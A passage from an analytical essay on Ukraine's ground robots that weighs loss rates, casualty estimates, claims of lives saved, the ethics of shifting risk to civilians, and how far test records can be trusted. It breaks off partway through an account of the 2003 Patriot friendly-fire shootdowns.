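The published losses allow only a rough guess at how often a robot is lost on a trip. In late 2025 Maksym Vasylchenko, who heads the robot manufacturer Tencore, said that one brigade had reported losing two to five ground robots a day. He did not name the brigade, and Bidochko does not report how many trips it was making. Bidochko does report that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots were delivering 300 tons a month by January 2026. Each robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), so 300 tons would take around 1,200 trips, or 40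 a day. If the unnamed brigade was making as many trips, it was losing a robot on about 5% to 13% of them.

This could easily be wrong. The two figures may come from different brigades. In November 2025, 67 units logged about 2,900 missions, an average of 43 each, which is fewer than the 60 to 150 robots that Vasylchenko's brigade would have lost in a month. Either that brigade was making far more trips than most, or many of its robots were not arriving. A robot can also fail without being lost, such as when it gets stuck and drives home the next night. The invented 20% is plausible, but it is not an estimate.

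Individual robots can last much longer than these losses suggest. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports one soldier's account of a vehicle that made 18 trips in a month and was moving for 88.5 hours. This case may not be typical, because soldiers are more likely to talk about a robot that survived than one that hit a mine on its first trip. The trips were also slow, averaging nearly five hours each, which matters little when delivering water but could be fatal when evacuating someone who is bleeding.

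Russia's experience shows what happens when robots fail too often. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that over 500 Russian ground robots were destroyed or knocked out in August alone. By November Ukraine was claiming more than 4,000 hits for the year and saying that the losses were forcing Russia to send troops and armour on supply runs again. This is the same problem as the follow-up trip in the worked example, but across an army. The tally is doubtful, though. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's own count for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213. Some robots may have survived a hit or been hit several times, and the people who attacked the robots also counted the hits.

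### Loads and prices

The worked example is biased against the robot in one respect, because it compares one robot trip with one trip by two soldiers. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* puts the load for a soldier on foot at 40 to 50 kilograms, so two soldiers would need about three trips to carry what a robot carries in one.

On the invented numbers, three trips by soldiers have expected casualties of 0.18. Sending the robot reduces this to 0.044 if soldiers have to make all three trips whenever it fails. The robot then prevents 0.136 expected casualties, compared with 0.04 when it replaces a single trip. The right comparison depends on what the squad needs. The robot replaces three trips if the squad needs 250 kilograms of ammunition and timber, but only one trip by two soldiers if it needs two batteries and some water, in which case the robot's spare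 capacity doesn't prevent any more casualties.

The same reasoning applies to evacuation, since moving one wounded soldier may expose a medic and two stretcher-bearers. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead. But few units use robots as much. In March 2026 the brigade ranked first on the ministry's list of units by credits earned for robot missions, according to *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs*.

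The price of a robot seldom changes whether it is better to send a robot or a soldier. One official marketplace had delivered 1,028 robots by June 2026 for about 487 million hryvnias, or roughly 474,000 hryvnias each (on the order of $10,000). At a saving of 0.04 casualties per run, 25 runs prevent one casualty. If one run in ten destroys a robot, those 25 runs destroy two and a half robots, worth about 1.2 million hryvnias. Few commanders would refuse to pay that to keep a soldier from being killed or wounded.

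Older habits can make commanders reluctant to risk a machine instead of a soldier, even when the comparison favors sending the machine. Bidochko's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (2026) observes that most armies of the former Soviet Union inherited a system in which officers sign for equipment and missing items are investigated, while the army expects to replace people. An officer in such an army might find it easier to explain a wounded soldier than a missing vehicle. Bidochko argues that Ukraine has reversed these priorities.

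### Robots that fight

The remote-controlled vehicle that reportedly held a position for 45 days spared the soldiers who would otherwise have been there, but the comparison should also include its roughly 22 service visits. If two people made each visit and each faced the example's 3% risk, the expected casualties from the visits alone would be 1.3. That may still be much safer than living in a trench under drones for six weeks.

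One success is also little evidence of how often robots can hold ground. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks they would probably struggle, and compares them to tanks without infantry support. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports both his doubts and the claim about the 45 days.

Russian soldiers have also surrendered to robots. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that unmanned machines had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine will unite with European security system* connects this to an operation by the 3rd Assault Brigade in July 2025. In *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution*, Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the robot unit, says infantry waited five kilometres away while a robot packed with explosives blew up the entrance to a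 Russian shelter. When a second robot approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign to surrender, and aerial drones led two of them to the Ukrainian lines. The infantry then went in and took over the position.

The robots replaced soldiers in the assault, usually the most dangerous part, but soldiers still had to cross the ground afterwards. Kottasová and colleagues found it hard to corroborate the claim that this was the first such capture.

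Other attacks have been carried out without sending soldiers to the target. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes one near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, where operators used two ground robots with heavy machine guns and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings.

Failures get less publicity than successes, and the largest reported robot assault failed. Around 30 October 2026, at least 28 ground robots advanced on Russian positions in daylight, eight carrying explosives and twenty carrying grenade launchers. According to Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, the Russians apparently saw them from a long way off and stopped them, mostly with small attack drones. It is unclear whether any robot got close enough to attack. The reports come from the Russian side, as the headline of Defense Express' *russian Sources Report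 Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* indicates, and the Russians had good reason to publicise a victory.

If the reports are accurate, the assault failed, but no attacking infantry died, which is a real advantage over a failed infantry assault. An attack that fails for lack of infantry may still have to be repeated, perhaps with infantry, so the comparison should include the second attempt, just as it should include the follow-up supply run. Axe also describes smaller robot-led attacks that succeeded during a Ukrainian counteroffensive earlier in the year, when heavy drones carried armed robots over contested ground and set them down next to Russian positions.

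### What holds robots back

RAND names three obstacles to robots fighting as infantry: rough ground, the radio or cable link to the operator, and the difficulty of autonomous driving. The obstacles are connected. A robot that loses its link could carry on if it could drive itself, but finding a way through craters and rubble takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computer on board makes the robot more expensive and complicated, while putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on a link again.

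Terrain also causes trouble for supply robots, which have to cross mud and undergrowth that aerial drones fly over. Bidochko reports that machines that do well on test ranges often meet their hardest ground for the first time in combat. Robots also cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can, according to Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

Jamming can stop many robots on the same day. Since mid-2026 Russia has used dedicated equipment to flood the frequencies of Starlink, the satellite internet service many operators use to steer their robots. If a commander is counting on a second robot to replace the first, jamming may disable both, and soldiers then have to go on a day when the enemy is unusually well prepared.

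Factory output also limits the use of robots. Kizilov (2026) reports in *Zelenskyy orders supply of 50,000 ground robotic systems to military in 2026* that Zelensky ordered officials in April 2026 to supply at least 50,000 ground robots during the year. But Ukraine has about 150 front-line brigades, and if every one lost robots as fast as Vasylchenko's brigade, the army would need at least 110,000 a year just to replace them. Most brigades cannot use robots that intensively, and their commanders have to decide which trips to send a robot on.

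Each extra robot generally requires another operator, and the head of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. RAND concludes that remote control does not drastically reduce how many personnel an army needs, although the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot.

The Third Army Corps plans to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026. Some of the soldiers who leave the trenches will presumably become operators and mechanics, so the corps may have fewer people in danger without becoming a third smaller. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) notes that the target is one corps's ambition and not a plan for the whole army. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the corps, told Reuters that infantry now perform 10% of the tasks they did before drones became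 widespread. If so, robots still can't do much of the remaining work, including work in buildings and trenches.

### Did 22,000 missions save 22,000 lives?

President Zelensky made a much bigger claim for the robots in his address *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026). He said they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, so "lives were saved more than 22,000 times".

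If each run saves 0.04 expected casualties, as in the worked example, 22,000 runs spare roughly 880 people from death or injury. That is about 4% of the number Zelensky gave, and some of those people would have been wounded, not killed. If the 22,000 includes only successful missions, the robots made more attempts, and the number of people spared is nearer 1,100.

The inputs are invented, so 880 is not an estimate of what happened, but it is hard to find numbers that would make the literal claim true. For each run to save one life, each of the two soldiers would have had to face about a 63% chance of dying on the trip. No army could have supplied its positions that way for three months. If each robot load replaced three trips by soldiers, the total would rise to about 3,000 casualties, still far short of the claim.

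Zelensky may only have meant that robots went 22,000 times where soldiers would otherwise have gone. That would be a claim about exposure to danger, which is much more reasonable than a claim about deaths. The ministry's later wording was more careful, saying in August that each mission "potentially" meant soldiers' lives saved, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026).

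Soldiers would almost certainly not have made every trip that ground robots made. Heavy aerial drones already deliver nearly all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions, so in places the alternative to a ground robot was another machine. Elsewhere, commanders might have sent supplies less often or pulled the position back. Having a robot also makes it easier to approve a squad's request for a generator. Missions more than tripled between January and August, and it is hard to believe that soldiers would otherwise have tripled their own trips under the same threat from enemy drones.

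Suppose soldiers would have made only half of the 22,000 trips. On the invented numbers, sending machines on those 11,000 trips prevents 440 casualties. The other 11,000 keep no soldiers off the path, but they still expose operators and recovery teams, causing 88 casualties. The net saving falls from 880 casualties to about 350. The extra trips may well have been worth making, because a squad with more ammunition and thicker timber over its heads is safer. But that safety comes from better supplies and can't be measured by counting missions.

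Whether soldiers would otherwise have been sent matters even more for attacks. According to CNN Portugal's *Os robôs estão a redefinir a guerra na Ucrânia* (2026), Zinkevych's unit calculated that 164 attacks with robots would otherwise have taken 2,300 soldiers. The unit expected half of them to be killed or wounded, and concluded that the robots had saved about a thousand Ukrainians. This works out to 14 soldiers and seven casualties per attack. An infantry assault on a defended position could quite possibly be that bloody, but a commander short of infantry is much less likely to have ordered 164 of them. If infantry would have made only 20 of the attacks, the robots spared about 140 people from death or injury. The other 144 attacks may have been good ones, but they spared no soldiers because none would have been sent.

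A 2024 model by the Ukrainian General Staff, which does not count missions, estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. Bidochko cautions that the estimate applies to a war with a fairly static front, a shortage of soldiers and drones constantly watching the supply routes. The 30% figure is also a forecast and an upper limit. Comparing actual casualties in similar brigades with many robots and with few would give better evidence, although the brigades that got robots first may also have had the best commanders and the most drones.

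## Who bears the risk that soldiers no longer run

The estimates in the last section included only casualties on the commander's own side. A machine that keeps soldiers out of danger can also raise or lower the risk to civilians. Risk transfer means lowering the risk to one group, such as soldiers, by raising it for another, such as civilians living where they fight.

An unarmed supply robot transfers very little risk from soldiers to civilians. Suppose a remote-controlled robot carries water through a half-abandoned village. It might run into someone in the dark, or an enemy drone might miss it and hit a house. But enemy drones would also attack two soldiers carrying the water, and those soldiers might shoot the wrong person. Most of the remaining risk falls on the robot's operators and recovery teams, who belong to the same army as the soldiers it replaces.

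### Clearing a building

An armed robot can transfer much of the soldiers' risk to others. Suppose enemy fighters hold a building where eight civilians may be sheltering. The commander can bomb the building, send in six soldiers, or send a remote-controlled robot with a gun. The table gives invented figures for the expected casualties of each choice, excluding enemy fighters. It lists the robot twice, once with an operator who shoots at the first movement on a blurred screen and once with an operator who waits and looks again.

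| Method | Soldiers | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the building | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Send six soldiers | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Send a robot, hasty operator | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Send a robot, patient operator | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The patient robot makes both soldiers and civilians safer, while the hasty robot makes soldiers safer by making civilians two and a half times as likely to be hurt. A commander who only added up the casualties would still prefer the hasty robot to the soldiers, because 0.40 is less than 0.46.

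A robot's operator can take a second look before firing because nobody has to fire the robot in self-defence. Strawser made the same argument about drone pilots. Ward, in *RPA Ethics*, says that crews of remote-controlled aircraft can also watch a target until civilians have left the area, and can steer a missile away if someone walks into the blast zone after launch. Ward's claim that it is simply false that these aircraft cause more civilian harm than other weapons is too confident, since Ward also concedes that reliable casualty figures do not exist.

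A crew with plenty of time to watch a target can still misjudge it. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a crew had tracked a white Toyota for about eight hours. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, report that the US Air Force's inspector general attributed the error to confirmation bias. The crew took what they saw as evidence for what they already believed, so more hours of watching would not necessarily have helped.

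### How much danger soldiers must accept for civilians

If the commander has no robot, sending soldiers into the building instead of bombing it prevents nearly four expected civilian casualties but adds 0.30 expected casualties among the soldiers. Two pairs of writers have argued for years about whether an army must accept that trade-off.

In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin published an ethical doctrine for fighting terrorists. Michael Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit attacked it in an article soon after the Gaza war of 2008–09. Yadlin was head of Israeli military intelligence when the argument began in 2009. Sloane's *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* summarises and criticises Walzer and Margalit's article.

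Margalit and Walzer imagine that the Lebanese militia Hezbollah has captured Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel, and is hiding among civilians there. The civilians might be Israelis, foreign volunteers who support Israel, foreign protesters who oppose its policies, or villagers whom Hezbollah has brought from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer think the Israeli army should accept the same limit on civilian deaths in all four cases. In general, they think an army should take as much care around the other side's civilians as it would around its own citizens. In their view, soldiers who come under fire from the roof of a building should try to get close enough to find out who is inside, or to aim at the fighters themselves, rather than pull back and call in artillery that may kill most of the people there.

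Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that they put their own soldiers ahead of foreign civilians only where the state lacks effective control of the territory. A state that has such control is responsible for everyone there and must act as a police force would. Without it, the army must still try to reduce civilian deaths, and they cite the more than 150,000 warning phone calls that Israel made during the Gaza war. But they regard a soldier as a citizen in uniform, to whom the state must justify any danger. Once the army has made effective efforts to spare civilians, they see no justification for endangering soldiers further for the sake of those who remain.

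Margalit and Walzer answer that no army controls the ground it is attacking, or it would not need to attack. If Israeli soldiers must take risks for the civilians in Manara, they must also take risks for civilians elsewhere. Warnings are not enough, because some people always stay. They may be ill, caring for someone who is, afraid of looters, or unable to find anywhere to go. The army therefore has to find out whether the civilians have left, which usually puts soldiers in danger.

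The argument resumed in 2016. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, complain that Walzer's demand that soldiers accept "some risk" is too vague to use, because every brigade commander would interpret it differently. They prefer to distinguish justified risk from excessive risk. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, thinks they consider whatever risk the mission requires justified and any risk added for the sake of civilians excessive, and so allow no additional risk.

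Walzer also argues that Kasher and Yadlin cannot consistently hold this position, because they accept the principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. Sometimes the safest attack for the soldiers would break that rule, and the army would have to choose a more dangerous one. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore already accepts some risk to soldiers for the sake of civilians. I think this is Walzer's strongest point, although Kasher and Yadlin could reply that a risk no lawful attack can avoid is part of the mission. The two sides would then disagree only about cases in which two attacks are both proportionate, but one is safer for soldiers and the other is safer for civilians.

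### What a machine changes in this dispute

Kasher and Yadlin describe a terrorist hiding in a building with civilians. The army can bomb the building, send infantry inside, or use a heavily armoured tractor to knock down walls until the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. They choose the tractor because it spares the civilians and puts its crew in no more danger than they already face in a war zone. This seems optimistic about the civilians, since people too ill to leave after a phone warning may also be too ill to leave a collapsing building.

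An army could do better by sending a robot into the building to see who is there. In their 2009 letter, Kasher and Yadlin agree that an army must accept costs to spare civilians, but say that a cost need not put anyone in jeopardy. Losing a robot is such a cost. So even on their view, an army with a suitable robot should generally risk losing it before bombing a building that may contain civilians. Walzer would presumably agree. The original disagreement returns if the robot breaks down and the commander again has to choose between sending in infantry and bombing the building.

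Sloane raises three objections to Margalit and Walzer's rule. First, it would allow a government that cares little about its own people, such as North Korea's, to treat enemy civilians just as badly. Second, it conflicts with the common belief that states may favour their own citizens to some degree. Third, no army has ever followed it. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without sending ground troops, and Sloane thinks it would almost certainly have fought differently if the civilians at risk had been American or western European. The third objection counts against the rule as a statement of law but much less as an ethical principle, because all armies may have been acting wrongly.

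(Margalit and Walzer do not want states to treat foreigners like citizens in every respect. In a later exchange with Shlomo Avineri and Zeev Sternhell, they say that the United States owes Afghans no health care. Their rule is about the danger that an army itself creates.)

When Ukrainian troops attack a Russian position in a Ukrainian village, any civilians there are probably the attackers' fellow citizens, as in the first version of the Manara story, so the attackers do not have to imagine that the civilians are their own.

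### A test of fairness

Simpson and Müller offer a test for whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. They designed it for autonomous weapons, but note that remote-controlled ones redistribute risk in the same way. Let *r*₁ be the risk of unjust death that civilians on the other side would face from an entirely human force, and *r*₂ the risk they would face from a force that includes the machines. The weapon must meet two conditions:

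1. *r*₂ must be lower than *r*₁.
2. *r*₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

The test answers the objection that an army with robots "offloads" its soldiers' risk onto foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller explain what is wrong with offloading through an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but makes one million people five times as likely to die as before. The second policy saves more lives, yet it seems unfair because, like the hasty robot, it endangers some people to make others safer.

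A policy that removes all risk from ten million people and halves it for the other ten million leaves ten expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. A machine that meets the first condition is like this policy. The soldiers gain more than the civilians, but the civilians gain too and could reasonably prefer the machine to the human force. Simpson and Müller concede that spreading the same benefit equally would be fairer. That option is unavailable because the technology removes the soldiers' risk and leaves civilians with some.

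With the invented numbers, the hasty robot fails the first condition because it raises expected civilian casualties from 0.16 to 0.40. The patient robot meets that condition because it lowers them to 0.08, but it would still fail the second if a better camera or a loudspeaker could reduce them to 0.04.

The second condition is hard to apply. Almost any robot could have a better camera, and if "feasible" ignores cost, hardly any cheap machine would meet it. Simpson and Müller say elsewhere that designers have to balance reliability against expense, so they probably mean every reasonable improvement. The commander then has to make a judgement much like the one Walzer's "some risk" requires, although it now concerns money and not soldiers' lives.

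The first condition depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If the army would have bombed the building, even the hasty robot cuts expected civilian casualties from 4.00 to 0.40. But even the patient robot makes the civilians worse off if the army would have left the building alone. Simpson and Müller compare the machine with human forces carrying out operations, and that comparison is fair when the operation would happen with or without the machine. If the attack is optional, the army also needs a good reason to attack.

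The test may be stricter than one based on Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine. Simpson and Müller say Kasher and Yadlin believe that soldiers may reduce their own risk by increasing the risk to the other side's civilians. If this were right, Simpson and Müller argue, an army could sometimes use a machine that fails the first condition. Kasher and Yadlin would object that this is not their view, at least for territory under a state's effective control.

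### Acceptable risk to civilians

A weapon could pass this test and still kill many civilians if the human force it replaced was careless. Talbert and Wolfendale judge the absolute level of risk, using what they call the Principle of the Moral Equality of Non-combatants. Under this principle, civilians in Afghanistan or Iraq have as strong a claim not to be harmed as civilians in the United States, other things being equal.

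To set a standard for acceptable risk, Talbert and Wolfendale ask American planners to imagine an enemy operation that endangers American civilians. The planners should take at least as much care abroad as they would demand from that enemy. Talbert and Wolfendale also mention a stricter standard, close to Margalit and Walzer's rule, under which planners would take as much care as if their own operation endangered Americans. They argue that current American practice fails even the more lenient standard.

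The lenient version works better in Sloane's North Korean example, because a government that neglects its own people may still demand great care from its enemies. But a government can demand more care than any army could deliver. The standard works only if planners ask what they could reasonably demand, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

Talbert and Wolfendale mainly criticise the habit of describing civilian deaths from American drone strikes as "honest mistakes". One assumption behind that description, they argue, is that civilian deaths are inevitable. Against it they cite the political scientist Neta Crawford's finding that civilian deaths rose and fell when the United States changed its rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may fire. If so, the number of deaths was partly a matter of choice. The same would apply to the armed robot. Whoever writes the operator's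 instructions decides how long to wait before firing, and so helps to decide whether the robot is the hasty one or the patient one. (Who is to blame for the deaths that follow is a separate question.)

### Precautions in attack

The law of armed conflict does not set a numerical limit on civilian deaths. Besides the rules already described on excessive harm and the choice of weapons and methods, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and give warnings where circumstances permit.

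The United States has not joined the protocol. Its military acknowledges only a duty to take feasible precautions "in good faith", according to a legal commentary that Talbert and Wolfendale quote.

These duties apply to the armed robot but hardly at all to the supply robot. A robot can also change how much verification is feasible. A commander who has no safe way to look inside the building may have to rely on a distant camera and a neighbour's report. With a small scouting robot, it may be feasible to look in every room, and a decision to bomb without doing so is harder to justify.

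Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether attackers may count their own soldiers' safety in these judgements. The protocol's proportionality rule requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but does not specify whether soldiers' safety is part of that advantage. Kasher and Yadlin count reduced risk to soldiers as part of it, so an army may cause more civilian harm if that keeps its soldiers safer. Talbert and Wolfendale read the law as requiring attackers to choose options that reduce civilian harm, even at some added risk to soldiers. Sloane leaves open how far the law can reasonably require armies to systematically risk their soldiers to spare civilians.

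A suitable robot makes this disagreement less important. Even if the commander may count the soldiers' safety as an advantage of bombing the building, bombing has that advantage only over sending soldiers inside. If a robot can go in instead, the commander needs another reason to bomb, such as an attack that the fighters are about to launch. The more an army relies on machines, the less often it can justify civilian deaths by the need to protect its soldiers.

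### Whether leaders become readier to use force

Critics also worry about risk transfer on a larger scale. Sháněl (2026), in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier*, accepts robots for supply and bomb disposal but fears that governments will find it easier to fight if fewer of their soldiers die. If so, robots could reduce the risk in every operation and still increase total harm, because there would be more operations. Simpson and Müller call this a serious objection but do not try to answer it.

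Ward thinks the worry mostly reveals distrust of American leaders' judgement. But supporters of democratic checks on war don't usually want to rely on that judgement alone, and Ward also recommends closer oversight by Congress.

In the best-known experiment on public opinion, James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories, assigned at random, about a planned American attack in Yemen. Each story paired one of three methods (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with one of four aims: fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a foreign state for threatening oil shipments, or protecting a government from its internal opponents. About 300 people read each story. Participants then rated their support for the attack on a four-point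 scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

Readers supported drone strikes more than ground troops for all four aims, and more than piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings. Average support for drones was just below "somewhat approve", and switching to another method lowered it only slightly. The difference in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as that between men and women, and similar to or smaller than that between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public in favour of an attack but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

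Even this small effect may not be entirely due to casualties. People who read about ground troops expected more American casualties, but they may also have expected a longer and more expensive war. Opinion polls from 2014 suggest people care about success as well as safety. In a Quinnipiac poll on attacking the Islamic State group, more Americans preferred drones and cruise missiles to piloted aircraft, but the largest group wanted both.

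### When the enemy destroys the machine

Machines may also affect what happens after the fighting starts. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew on board could explain such differences.

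Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a remote-controlled Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

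All three teams that lost a crew proposed retaliatory military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. That is suggestive for such a small study, and Lin-Greenberg reports that a survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

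MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg, in a later book, extends the argument to states in general and concludes that they use drones more readily in disputes but are less likely to retaliate when they lose one. Machines might therefore cause more clashes but make each one less likely to grow into a war, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Neither experiment observed a real war. Walsh and Schulzke measured whether people approved of a hypothetical attack, not whether a president would order one. Lin-Greenberg's players had no live opponent and made only one decision. A real enemy that expected no retaliation might shoot down more drones, until the losses became too serious to ignore. Both studies also concern American aircraft, and losing a ground robot in a contested trench may have quite different political effects from losing a drone near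 a border in peacetime.

### A state that is already defending itself

The argument that robots make leaders readier to fight is strongest for a government choosing whether to start a war far from home. Ukraine entered this war because it was invaded, not because it had robots. Robots might still affect how long it keeps fighting or which attacks it orders. But if a defender has good reason to fight, being able to continue with fewer deaths is an advantage. The same machines also let an aggressor fight with fewer deaths, and Russia uses ground robots too.

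Using force more readily isn't always bad either. Walsh and Schulzke point out that drones might make governments more willing to stop mass killings abroad. Whether that would be an improvement depends on which wars those governments joined and how they fought them.

Even where using machines makes a government more willing to go to war, that is a poor reason for a commander to send soldiers instead. The soldiers would be risking their lives so that their deaths might restrain their government. That is hard to justify to them, especially when a legislature could do so by refusing money or permission.

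The worry matters more when the commander is deciding how often to attack. Suppose the patient robot halves expected civilian casualties, from 0.16 to 0.08 per building, but the unit clears three times as many buildings because no soldiers have to go in. Expected civilian casualties then rise from 0.16 to 0.24 for each building that soldiers would have cleared. Each robot attack passes the first half of Simpson and Müller's test, but the campaign as a whole fails it unless the extra attacks replaced something worse, such as bombing the buildings.

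## Judging whether the machine can do the task and how closely to supervise it

In the comparisons so far, the machine's abilities were given. The hypothetical supply robot failed on 20% of its runs, and the operator of the robot in the building looked twice before shooting. A real commander has to find out such facts, often from a manufacturer's claims, a test report and other units' stories.

The commander needs to know whether anyone has tested the machine on this task, on similar ground, and against an enemy who jams radio links and uses decoys. The commander also needs to know what the machine does when it loses contact with its operators, and whether they can tell from their screens what it is doing and will do next. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, treats three weaknesses as largely determined by the time an army fields a system: failure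 in unfamiliar situations, behaviour nobody can explain, and vulnerability to deception. The commander can still choose where to use the machine and how closely to supervise it.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the manufacturer reports 20 test runs without a failure. The robot could still be unreliable, because one that fails one time in ten would get through 20 runs in a row about 12% of the time.

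If a machine fails on a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 14% (the shortcut gives 15%). Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, or about 470 if one fails.

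The number of runs the commander should ask for depends on how serious a failure would be. The first two rows of the table use the break-even rates from the earlier worked example.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 87% (routine supply) | 2 |
| Below 20% (urgent evacuation) | 14 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A unit can learn enough to start using a supply robot by trying it out for a few nights. But showing that an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong person less than once in a thousand engagements takes about 3,000 trials without such an error, and no front-line unit could stage that many.

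The runs also have to resemble the job. Suppose a robot completes 300 runs without a failure, but the enemy jammed its link on only six of them. The commander then has only six trials of how it performs when jammed, and six trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 39%. If the enemy starts jamming every night, the other 294 runs are almost no help in predicting what will happen. Similarly, runs in which a robot drives itself along a route another vehicle has just scanned, as the Lava regiment's did, are almost no help in predicting how it will do on a route with no scan.

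Records from the field could fill some of these gaps, but only if they include failures, which Ukraine's mission totals do not.

### When the link fails

A remote-controlled machine that loses its link can stop, turn back or carry on. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, flies to an emergency airfield and lands itself, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control of such weapons. A ground robot rarely has such a safe place to go. If it stops, it sits in the open until an enemy drone finds it or someone fetches it. If it turns back, the squad it was supplying gets no water, and the robot needs software good enough to retrace its route. Carrying on requires even better software, and nobody can intervene if a friendly patrol is in the way.

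The best response to a lost link can change during one trip. A supply robot 200 metres from the squad should probably carry on, while one that has just set out should return. If the robot is carrying a wounded person, stopping is usually the worst option. The operator should know before the robot leaves whether it will continue, return or stop, because there is no way to check after the link fails.

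If an armed robot loses the link to its operator and continues to choose targets and shoot at them, it is an autonomous weapon system by the American definition, even if the army bought it as a remote-controlled one. If it holds its fire until the link returns, the enemy can keep it from shooting by jamming the link. A commander who relies on such a robot to hold a position therefore needs soldiers close enough to take over, which exposes them to some of the danger the robot was supposed to remove.

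### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the contractor's engineers. Safeguard was built for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when the risk of hitting something friendly hardly mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Its first crews, in 1984, had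 instructions not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of an interception. Patriot reportedly came close to hitting friendly aircraft but hit none, and the Army came home trusting the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against that trust. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that in it he had predicted everything that happened.

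The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment sent a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

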